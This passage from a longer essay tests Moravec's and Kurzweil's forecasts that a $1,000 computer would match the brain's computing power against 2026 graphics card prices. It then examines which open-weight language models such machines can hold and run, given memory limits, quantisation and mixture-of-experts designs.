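Grace also estimated the 2015 cost of computing as fast as a human brain. She converted Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions a second into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which cost around $3 an hour. With Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶, the cost was about $1,000 an hour. She remarked that if Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so either his estimate was too low or machine intelligence needed something besides cheap hardware.

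Later spending supports Grace's side of the argument about price. Epoch AI estimates that an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, cost about $26,000 in 2025. Epoch's sales figures for AI chips add up to roughly $60 billion in the last quarter of that year. Moravec had compared one supercomputer with one artificial human, but a company can share an expensive machine among thousands of customers.

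A price of $1,000 makes more sense as a limit on what one researcher can experiment with. According to Moravec, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. Researchers had less money for each machine, so they bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones. They moved from computers costing millions to a $100,000 Vax, then to a $10,000 workstation, and by 1990 to a $1,000 personal computer. After that they had no need for anything cheaper, so the gains went into speed. A typical AI program had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

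### A century of falling prices

Moravec plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would have bought, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Between 1900 and 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold improvement over calculation by hand, which is about ten doublings, or one every four years. From 1940 to 1980, as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then integrated circuits, the speed $1,000 would buy grew a millionfold, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

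Kurzweil found a similar pattern in a smaller set of 49 machines. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he reported a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Both men used graphs on which each step up the scale multiplies the speed by the same amount, so steady doubling makes a straight line. Their lines curved upwards because the doublings were coming faster.

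Kurzweil thought this acceleration was a general law. He set out the mathematics in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", part of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumed that the computing speed a fixed sum buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that speed. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then added that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, which makes the doubling time keep shrinking.

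The conclusion depends on the assumptions, and Kurzweil gave no independent measurement of W. What he could do was fit a curve to the prices of twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his curve is

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00.

For 2023 it gives 10¹⁶, his figure for the brain.

Moravec relied more on the industry's record of solving its problems. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers wrote that progress was nearly over because the details were almost as small as the wavelength of the light that printed them and chips would soon produce too much heat. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better materials, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres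 and a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars. Moravec expected existing methods to last another decade, and components that exploit quantum effects to replace them after that.

Kurzweil also expected the technology to change. He thought Moore's law, the observation that transistor density on a chip doubles about every two years, would end around 2019, and that chips with thousands of layers of circuits might continue the trend. The history gives good reason to distrust predictions that progress is about to stop, but it is much weaker evidence that speed will keep doubling every year. Progress could continue with a doubling every two or three years, which would lead to much later dates.

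### From the curve to a date

Moravec started from about 500 MIPS in 1998 and set a target of 100 million MIPS, 200,000 times as much. That takes about 17.6 doublings. Computers would reach the target around 2016 if each doubling took a year, in 2024 if each took 18 months, and in 2033 if each took two years.

Raising or lowering the estimate of the brain a hundredfold adds or removes 6.6 doublings. The table shows how this changes the forecast date.

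| Instructions per second needed | Doublings after 1998 | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 11.0 | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

A hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by seven to thirteen years. For Moravec's target, a doubling time of two years instead of one moves the date by almost eighteen years. The growth rate matters at least as much as the disagreements about neurons, which have received more attention.

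The starting point is slightly generous, because the laptop that Moravec used as an example in 1999 did just over 500 MIPS but cost $1,600. Scaling its speed down to match a $1,000 price makes every date in the table about two years later.

Moravec's published forecast was more cautious than his graph. He wrote that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS "before 2030", which allows almost 22 months for each doubling. If they had kept doubling every year, the pace he reported for the late 1990s, they would have reached that level fourteen years earlier.

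Kurzweil left less room for a slowdown and gave several dates. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain in 2019. As indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* points out, the price is $1,000 in the book's timeline but $4,000 in its text. The curve in his 2005 book reaches 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023. In 2008 he wrote that a $1,000 computer would match the brain "by around 2020", this time with a requirement of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

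Even the 2005 book gives two different dates for when $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the main text, which puts this in the early 2030s, but the curve in the appendix reaches that level in 2026.

### The slowdown after 1998

In 2008, ten years after his forecast, Moravec reported that a $1,099 MacBook laptop did about 10,000 MIPS. That was twenty times the 500 MIPS of 1998, so speed had doubled roughly every 2.3 years. Yearly doubling would have produced about 500,000 MIPS. He had also expected chips with several processors to exceed 100,000 MIPS within the decade, but the best desktop computers he mentioned in 2008 did 50,000.

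Moravec now wrote that closing the gap would take "only about 20 or 30 years", which moved the date from the 2020s to between 2028 and 2038. The remaining gap was ten-thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings, so he allowed 18 to 27 months per doubling.

Grace thought Moravec had lengthened the forecast because cost reductions had slowed since 1990. Moravec did write that reductions in cost and size had "abated", but he seems to have meant that robot builders had stopped buying cheaper computers and started buying faster ones. He did not present this as a slowdown in computing per dollar, although his own figures show one.

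Kurzweil's curve became too optimistic in the same decade. It gives about 800 MIPS per $1,000 for 1998, close to Moravec's figure, but about 300,000 for 2008, some thirty times what the MacBook could do. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts only the laptop's main processor. Graphics chips were already much faster at doing the same operation on many numbers at once, and most of the later progress towards the brain estimates came from them.

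Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 failed by a wide margin. Future and Cosmos (2019), a personal blog, tested the more lenient version, which allows $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 in 2019. It used an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil required. An iMac offers poor arithmetic performance for its price, but a better machine would also have missed the target. Even the RTX 4090, released three years later, reaches only 1/240 of it.

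Kurzweil's critics and admirers often disagree about how to score his predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct", and describes the scoring as contentious. His hardware forecast is easier to judge because it specifies a price, a year and a number of calculations.

### How fast prices have fallen since

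Comparing recent chips requires deciding what counts as an operation. A 32-bit number is precise to about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Circuits for short numbers are smaller and use less energy, so the same chip can do many more 4-bit operations per second than 32-bit ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit operations as its standard, and notes that AI training usually uses less precise numbers, which makes it faster.

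Epoch AI's longer study covers 470 graphics cards from 2006 to 2021. Across all of them, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for cards common in machine learning and 2.95 years for the fastest cards at any given time. All three rates are slower than the one Moravec's forecast required to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

A more recent study by Epoch AI looks at the AI chips that companies have bought since 2023. It accounts for different number formats by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Because the data cover only twelve quarters, the true doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to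 Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The study is weak evidence for a lasting trend because much of the growth came from this one change of chip generation.

A comparison over nine years gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Some of the improvement comes from designing chips for low-precision numbers, which are accurate enough for AI programs. Epoch AI found that the speed of machine-learning hardware doubled every 2.3 years in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and that special number formats and circuits added further gains.

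No recent measurement supports the steady yearly doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil saw in the 1990s, let alone a doubling time that keeps getting shorter.

### What $1,000 buys at the end of 2026

Consumer prices in the United States have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 in today's money. The difference matters because $1,000 now buys a good graphics card or a modest complete computer, but not both.

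TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026), a buying guide from 29 November, lists an entry-level RTX 5060 at $460, mainstream cards at $700 to $850, and the next tier at $900 to $1,000. The cheapest RTX 5070 Ti that Kampman had found in the Black Friday sales by 23 November cost $1,199 (*Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti*, 2026). A buyer could therefore build a computer around the RTX 5060 with $1,000, or around the RTX 5070 Ti with $2,000.

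Nvidia rates the RTX 5060 at about 19 trillion 32-bit operations a second and the RTX 5070 Ti at about 44 trillion. It advertises much larger figures for AI, such as 1,406 trillion for the RTX 5070 Ti. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros in a regular pattern, which the card can skip. Without skipping, the RTX 5070 Ti does about 700 trillion 4-bit operations a second and the RTX 5060 about 300 trillion.

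Small computers designed for AI do not provide speed at a lower price. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine about the size of a thick paperback, cost $3,999 when it went on sale in October 2025. Its advertised 1,000 trillion operations a second are also 4-bit operations with half the numbers skipped, so it is slower than the RTX 5070 Ti, though it has more memory.

Data-centre chips aren't a bargain either. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 implies that $1,000 spent on them buys about 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second. By the same measure, the RTX 5070 Ti still gives more arithmetic per dollar at its 2026 price. A $1,000 budget would also cover only one twenty-sixth of an H100, which is sold whole.

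### The memory shortage

All these speeds would have cost much less a year earlier. TechSpot's buying guide attributes the increase to AI's demand for chips, manufacturers' preference for more profitable business customers, and the rising price of memory, which every graphics card needs. Notebookcheck (2026) reported in February that memory, storage and processors, as well as graphics cards, were getting more expensive, and said the time of affordable desktop gaming PCs seemed to be over.

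According to TechSpot (2026), graphics card prices were at their lowest in November 2025. The cheapest RTX 5070 in the United States cost $480 that month and $550 in February 2026. Later that year, GamesRadar+ ran the headline *The RTX 5070 is creeping ever closer to $1,000* (2026).

More powerful cards also rose in price. In February, an RTX 5080 cost about $1,400 and an RTX 5090 about $3,500, according to Notebookcheck. By the end of October the RTX 5080 cost $2,000 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*), and by the end of November the RTX 5090 cost $6,500. Cheap cards rose too. TechSpot recorded an increase from $310 to $420 in a single month for the cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States.

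The RTX 5080 went on sale in January 2025 at an official price of $999. By October 2026, its computing power per dollar had halved, whereas Epoch AI's two trends would have raised it by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A buyer that month was therefore getting a quarter to a third of the computing power per dollar expected from the launch price and those trends.

A shortage like this may end when manufacturers build more factories. But it weakens the thousand-dollar forecast's assumption that progress in chips lowers prices for private buyers. In 2026, AI companies and private buyers were competing for the same memory, and the companies could pay more.

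### Which brain estimates has $1,000 reached?

The table compares the main estimates with the RTX 5070 Ti, the graphics card in a computer costing about $1,000 in 1998 money. It uses the card's peak speeds of 4.4 × 10¹³ operations a second with 32-bit numbers and 7 × 10¹⁴ with 4-bit numbers.

| Estimate of the brain | Card's speed as a share of it, 32-bit | Card's speed as a share of it, 4-bit | Verdict |
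|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² to 10¹³, Moravec's retina figure scaled by neuron number | 4 to 44 times | 70 to 700 times | Reached |
| 10¹⁴ instructions, or about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, Moravec | 1.5 times | 23 times | Reached |
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 1/23 | 7/10 | Nearly reached, but only with very short numbers |
| 10¹⁶, Kurzweil in 2005 | 1/230 | 1/14 | Not reached |
| 2 × 10¹⁶, Kurzweil in 1999 and 2008 | 1/450 | 1/29 | Not reached |
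| 10¹⁷, top of Carlsmith's range from synapse counts | 1/2,300 | 1/140 | Far off |
| 10¹⁸ and above, emulation of individual neurons | 1/23,000 or less | 1/1,400 or less | Far off |

Moravec's forecast has come true by its own criteria, about three years early. It required 17.6 doublings, which took an average of about 20 months each. But a complete computer for $1,000 in 2026 money, with an RTX 5060, has only about two-thirds of the required speed in 32-bit arithmetic, and reaches that speed only by using numbers shorter than 32 bits.

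The forecast's success also depends on treating a graphics card's operations as equivalent to an ordinary processor's instructions. This is reasonable for the work Moravec had in mind, because his estimate came from programs that find edges in images, and graphics cards are best at applying one simple operation to a million points. A program that must constantly choose between different steps would use much less of the same card's capacity.

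The RTX 5070 Ti nearly reaches Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, which is a fair comparison if a synapse's strength needs only sixteen levels. Moravec allowed each synapse one byte, or eight bits. At that precision, the card does about 350 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of Carlsmith's figure.

Even Kurzweil's larger budget can't buy a computer that meets his requirement. That budget, $4,000 in 1999 dollars, is about $8,000 today, enough for a computer with a $6,500 RTX 5090. Without skipping zeros, that card does about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second, a twelfth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ he required. His 2005 curve, which predicted 10¹⁷ operations a second for $1,000 by 2026, is too high by a factor of at least 140.

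If performance per dollar resumes doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years from its late-2026 level, a computer at Moravec's price will reach 10¹⁶ operations a second between about 2033 and 2036 in 4-bit arithmetic, and between 2040 and 2046 in 32-bit. If card prices fall back by half once memory is plentiful again, those dates would be about two years earlier, but if memory stays scarce, they will be later.

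## What one affordable computer can hold and run

A graphics card in a computer at Moravec's price now does arithmetic about as fast as he thought the brain required. But it has less than a six-thousandth of the memory he estimated for the brain in the same forecast. A processor can't work on numbers that don't fit in memory or haven't arrived from it yet, so memory often limits what an affordable machine can run long before arithmetic speed does.

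### Moravec's memory estimate

Moravec noticed that computers had kept roughly the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history, which he put at one megabyte per MIPS (million instructions per second). The earliest electronic machines had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million of each, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 had a trillion. He thought customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory.

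He then estimated the brain's memory from its synapses, where most of it seems to be. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. He had estimated its speed at 100 million MIPS, so the brain fits the ratio too. But one byte per synapse was a guess, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The RTX 5070 Ti, the card in the comparison above, has 16 gigabytes of memory. At 44 trillion operations a second, it would need 44 terabytes to match Moravec's ratio of memory to speed. He allowed for exceptions such as audio and video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and graphics cards are an extreme case. Even a laptop with 128 gigabytes, the most Apple offers in a MacBook Pro, has less than 1/700 of the memory he estimated for the brain.

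Hard disks could supply the missing capacity, but they would be too slow. Five 20-terabyte disks would hold 100 terabytes, but at a typical 250 megabytes a second each, they would take about 22 hours to read all of it once, compared with the one second allowed under Moravec's ratio.

A machine may not need 100 terabytes, though. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) described Kimi K3 in July, when it was the largest open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or one for every 36 synapses in Moravec's estimate. Models with a hundredth as many parameters can write working software. The brain's memory, like its speed, is enough for intelligence but may be more than is necessary.

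### Two formulas

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To run at full speed, it needs all its parameters in fast memory, and the space they take is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, so it should take up 1.51 terabytes. Newkirk (2026) reports the same size in *GLM-5.2*.

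The second formula gives the highest speed at which one user can receive text:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Each new token depends on the one before, so the processor normally has to read the parameters again for every token. It does only about two operations with each parameter, then waits for the next one.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 35 gigabytes of memory. The machine has to read all of it to produce each token, so at one terabyte a second it can produce at most about 28 tokens a second. Each token also takes around 140 billion operations. A processor as fast as the RTX 5070 Ti could do that arithmetic for more than 300 tokens a second, so more than nine-tenths of its computing speed would go unused.

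Real machines come fairly close to this limit. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads about 40 gigabytes per token in practice, and an Apple laptop with a bandwidth of 546 gigabytes a second produces 8 to 12 tokens a second. The formula gives a limit of just under 14.

Data centres get much more out of the same bandwidth because they serve many people at once. The processor reads a parameter once and uses it in dozens of conversations before moving on to the next parameter. Someone alone at home can't spread each read across many conversations. Multi-token prediction partly makes up for this by having the model guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses in a single pass through its parameters. But it needs extra memory, and Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that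 some of the machines it tested did not have enough.

The parameters also have to share the memory with other data. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming card needs about 2 gigabytes for general overhead and 7 gigabytes for the data a model stores while processing a text of 8,000 tokens. A 24-gigabyte card therefore has room for about 27 billion parameters at just over 4 bits each, and a 32-gigabyte card for about 40 billion. On the same assumptions, the RTX 5070 Ti has room for about 12 billion. The 8-gigabyte RTX 5060, the card in a complete $1,000 computer, has no room for parameters unless the text is shorter. These last two results are a little pessimistic, since smaller models usually store less data for the same text.

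### Three ways to fit in more ability

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, it rounds every parameter to the nearest of sixteen levels. It usually works in small blocks and stores a scale for each, so 4-bit models take slightly more than half a byte per parameter. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to about a quarter and makes the model up to four times as fast, because the processor has about a quarter as much data to read.

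The rounding makes the model slightly worse. Hugging Face estimates that rounding to 4 bits lowers a model's score by one to three points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best models that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run in May 2026 scored between 40 and 50 on that index. Rounding to 2 bits makes a model worse still, so programmers often use 2 bits for most of the parameters and 8 for the most sensitive ones. One such version of DeepSeek V4 Flash fits 284 billion parameters into 81 gigabytes. OpenAI avoided the loss from rounding gpt-oss-120B by releasing it in a 4-bit format from the start.

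A loss of a few points on a test may matter more in long tasks. Ellis (2026), who used local models in his small software business, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that they sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up. This was worst in versions quantised to fit a consumer card. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, it has a 61% chance of getting through fifty steps without one. At 2% per step, the chance falls to 36%.

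The second technique, mixture-of-experts, leaves most of the model idle at any moment. Designers divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small routing program picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, has 256 experts. For each token it uses eight of them, plus one that is always active (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*), so it reads only 3.8 billion of its 35 billion main parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads 1.9 gigabytes per token instead of 17.5. On a machine that reads memory at one terabyte a second, this raises the speed limit from 57 tokens a second to more than 500.

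A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory, because the next token may require any of the experts and the machine has to keep them all within reach. Yet it is less capable than a "dense" model of the same total size, which uses every parameter for every token. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), a dense Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters scored 42, the same as a mixture-of-experts model from the same family with 122 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the dense model needs about 14 gigabytes and the other about 61. But the dense model runs more slowly. In *The LLM Time Machine*, jhammant found that its successor, Qwen 3.6 27B, beat all the mixture-of-experts models compared on benchmarks but ran slower than any of them.

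Mixture-of-experts models suit cheap computers because they run at a tolerable speed even from slow memory. A desktop PC's ordinary memory supplies around 80 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of what the RTX 5070 Ti gets from its own memory. At that rate, a 17-gigabyte dense model produces fewer than five tokens a second, while Qwen4-35B-A3B could produce up to about 40, which is faster than most people read.

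In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on answers from its much larger R1 model. According to Epoch AI's data, the original Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the distilled version scored 62% with the same number of parameters. OpenAI's o1, then among the best models, had scored 75% a month earlier.

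Some of that gain requires more computation each time the model is used. The smaller model learned from R1 to work through a problem at length before answering, so it writes many more tokens per question. Distillation also requires somebody to have built and run the larger model first, so it lowers the cost of running an intelligent program but does little to reduce the hardware needed to create one.

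Small models also have trouble storing facts. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, while GPT-5 at its medium setting scored −10, although the two had the same overall score on the Intelligence Index. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis concluded that small models can't close this gap just by reasoning for longer. An internet connection may help, since a model can look up facts it can't store, but then the machine is no longer working alone.

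### What one machine could run in late 2026

By December 2026 the best open-weight models for home computers were close in performance to some commercial models that run only in data centres. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). It was only one point behind GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, more than sixty times as many as Qwen has.

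Qwen4-35B-A3B is better still. It scored 25 on the index, compared with 20 for Qwen 3.8 27B, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. These scores are lower than those from August because Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder version of the index. Qwen4 was three points behind GPT-6 Luna and ahead of every other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters.

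智东西 reports that the model runs in 18 gigabytes of memory, which is about what its 35 billion main parameters take up at 4 bits each. But Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, lists 57 billion parameters in all. Most of the difference is a table of entries for short sequences of tokens. The model needs only a few entries at a time, so the table can presumably stay in slower memory.

The table below applies the two formulas to five machines. It gives the highest possible speed for one user, in tokens per second, when the entire model is in the machine's fastest memory. Actual speeds are lower, especially for mixture-of-experts models, because other work takes up a larger share of their running time.

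| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Qwen 3.8 27B (17 GB) | Dense 70-billion model (35 GB) | Qwen4-35B-A3B (18 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with RTX 5060 | 8 GB | 448 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| PC with RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | 896 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| PC with RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,800 | 106 | Does not fit | 950 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 | 16 | 8 | 140 |
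| MacBook Pro with M5 Max chip | 128 GB | 614 | 36 | 18 | 320 |

The top two machines are closest to Moravec's price, but neither can hold the best small models in its graphics memory. The RTX 5070 Ti is one or two gigabytes short. Its owner could keep part of the model in the PC's ordinary memory, which works well for Qwen4-35B-A3B but badly for a dense model. Rounding the parameters more coarsely would also make either model fit, but it would cause the problems Ellis described.

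A smaller model, K2 Horizon 7B, is another option. Its 7 billion parameters take up about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits even on the RTX 5060. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* rates it at 263 on a different scale, the Progress Index, against 303 for Qwen 3.8 27B and 254 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. In April, Gemma 4 31B had matched GPT-5 at its low setting on the Intelligence Index. So a complete computer for $1,000 could probably run a model comparable to GPT-5 at that setting in late 2026, although comparing across two indices is a rough method.

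Larger machines have improved more through better models than through better hardware. Hugging Face looked for the best open-weight model that ran at five tokens a second or more on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The best one scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Over the same period, the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes and its bandwidth rose by about half. Hugging Face described the rise in scores as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but this doubling time has no clear meaning, because a score of 20 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The improvement is still large, since a score of 42 on this version of the index matched GPT-5 at its medium setting.

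### How far behind the frontier?

Epoch AI's August 2025 study measured how many months the best open-weight models that fit on the top gaming card of the time, first the RTX 4090 and then the RTX 5090, lagged behind the best commercial models. The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, a little over seven months on GPQA-Diamond and on a general knowledge test, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on which answers people preferred. Epoch AI warned that the lag in everyday use may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

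Epoch AI had not updated this study by the end of October 2026, but other data suggest that the delay was still short. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GPT-5.4 was the first commercial model to score 51 on the Intelligence Index. It came out 3.4 months before GLM-5.2, which puts its release in early March 2026. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 about five months later, in August. By then the frontier was higher, since Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 in June.

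Other tests show a longer lag. A small open-weight model can't be ahead of the best open-weight model of any size, so models on home computers lag at least as much as the best open-weight models do. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the best open-weight models were four months behind in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

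Two more comparisons come from the discussion of *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, tested the open-weight Kimi K2 in November 2025 and found it about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from February 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, Kimi K2.5 from January 2026 did worse than Grok 4 from July 2025.

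A programmer in the same discussion, who has access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, finds that the smaller model needs close supervision but still automates a lot of boring work. Ellis also did not trust the models running on his expensive professional graphics card to work unsupervised, even though the card paid for itself within two or three months.

All these delays are for models that need a lot of memory, and the RTX 5090 has more than doubled in price since Epoch AI's study. The delay for a $1,000 computer is longer. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and its low setting was not the best available at the time. If K2 Horizon 7B is about as good as GPT-5 at that setting, a $1,000 computer was at least fifteen months behind the best models in November 2026.

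### The hardware behind the largest models

Companies rarely reveal how much hardware they use to run their largest models. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026), who had helped run large AI training systems at Microsoft, estimated the hardware used for one of them from its price. He calls it only OpenAI's "magic" model, but its release in February 2025 and withdrawal that July match GPT-4.5.

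OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token for this model as for GPT-4o, its main model at the time. Lockwood reasoned that if the profit margins were similar, the larger model needed about 15 times as many graphics processors. He assumed that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to fit on one standard server with eight H100 processors, because spreading a model over several servers adds cost and complexity. The larger model would therefore need about 15 such servers, or 120 processors.

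Both assumptions could be wrong by a large factor. A company may also charge more for a model that few people use, because fewer customers share each copy. If GPT-4o needed only two processors, the same reasoning gives 30 H100s instead of 120. The memory formula also suggests that 120 is high. That many H100s have 9.6 terabytes of memory, enough for more than 9 trillion parameters at 8 bits, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so nobody outside the company can check. But even 30 H100s would have cost about $780,000 at 2025 prices.

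Open-weight models are easier to assess because their sizes are public. Stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards or 11 of the largest MacBook Pros, before counting the space needed for the text the model is working on. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits needs 377 gigabytes, or three such laptops.

One ordinary computer can run a 1.5-terabyte model, but slowly. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes a program that does this with only 25 gigabytes of main memory, and calls it slow. Most of the model has to stay on a disk. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so reading the whole model for each token would take more than three and a half minutes. If a mixture-of-experts design needed only a twentieth of the parameters for each token, and read all of them from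 the disk, each token would still take over ten seconds. At that speed, an answer of 20,000 tokens would take about two and a half days.

Lockwood thinks the largest models were a mistake. OpenAI withdrew its expensive model after five months, while its first reasoning model was a success and was probably much cheaper to train and run. He expects developers to concentrate on smaller, better-designed models. The performance of Qwen 3.8 27B supports his view, but Kimi K3 shows that at least one company still found it worthwhile to make models bigger in 2026.

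### Long reasoning and repeated attempts

Smaller models need less memory for their parameters, but people now use reasoning models, which push the requirement up again by writing out their working before they answer, often at great length. Qwen3.5 27B wrote 98 million tokens to complete the tests in the Intelligence Index and scored 42, compared with 25 million tokens and a score of 37 when reasoning was switched off. An RTX 5090 running a 17-gigabyte model at its maximum speed, one question at a time, would take nearly eleven days to write 98 million tokens and less than three to write 25 million.

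Gemma 4 31B needed only 39 million tokens to score 39, so some models reason with far fewer tokens than others. But token use is generally rising. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the average answer from a reasoning model was getting five times longer each year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

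Long answers use memory as well as time. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, in what is called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. In Epoch AI's example, the cache grows from about 7 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens to 16 gigabytes at 20,000, a typical length for the reasoning models of 2025. With a 16-gigabyte cache, a 24-gigabyte card has room for a model of fewer than 11 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, and a 32-gigabyte card has room for about 25 billion instead of 40 billion.

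The processor must also read the cache for every new token, which adds to the bytes in the second formula. Hugging Face found that recent MacBook Pros lost 30 to 50% of their speed once the text exceeded about 10,000 tokens. Newer designs cache much less data for each token, and Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts texts of up to a million tokens. These designs reduce the problem, but an AI agent working for hours on a large software project produces far more text than a person asking questions.

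Many of the best results come from letting a model attempt the same problem many times and choosing the best answer. A single machine can run several attempts at once, using each reading of the parameters for all of them, as a data centre does for its customers' requests. But each attempt needs its own cache. A hundred attempts of 20,000 tokens, each with a 16-gigabyte cache, would need 1.6 terabytes, more than the parameters of Kimi K3 take up at 4 bits.

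The computer can instead run the attempts one after another. At 28 tokens a second, the speed of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, one attempt takes 12 minutes and a hundred take about 20 hours. A company with a hundred such machines could have all the answers in 12 minutes.

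## Whether better software would make an ordinary computer enough

Most of the improvement in what a MacBook Pro could run between 2024 and 2026 came from better software. Some researchers think software could go much further, and that ordinary computers have been powerful enough for machine intelligence for years or even decades. If they are right, only the program is missing, and nobody needs to wait for cheaper chips or connect thousands of computers.

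### Were old computers already fast enough?

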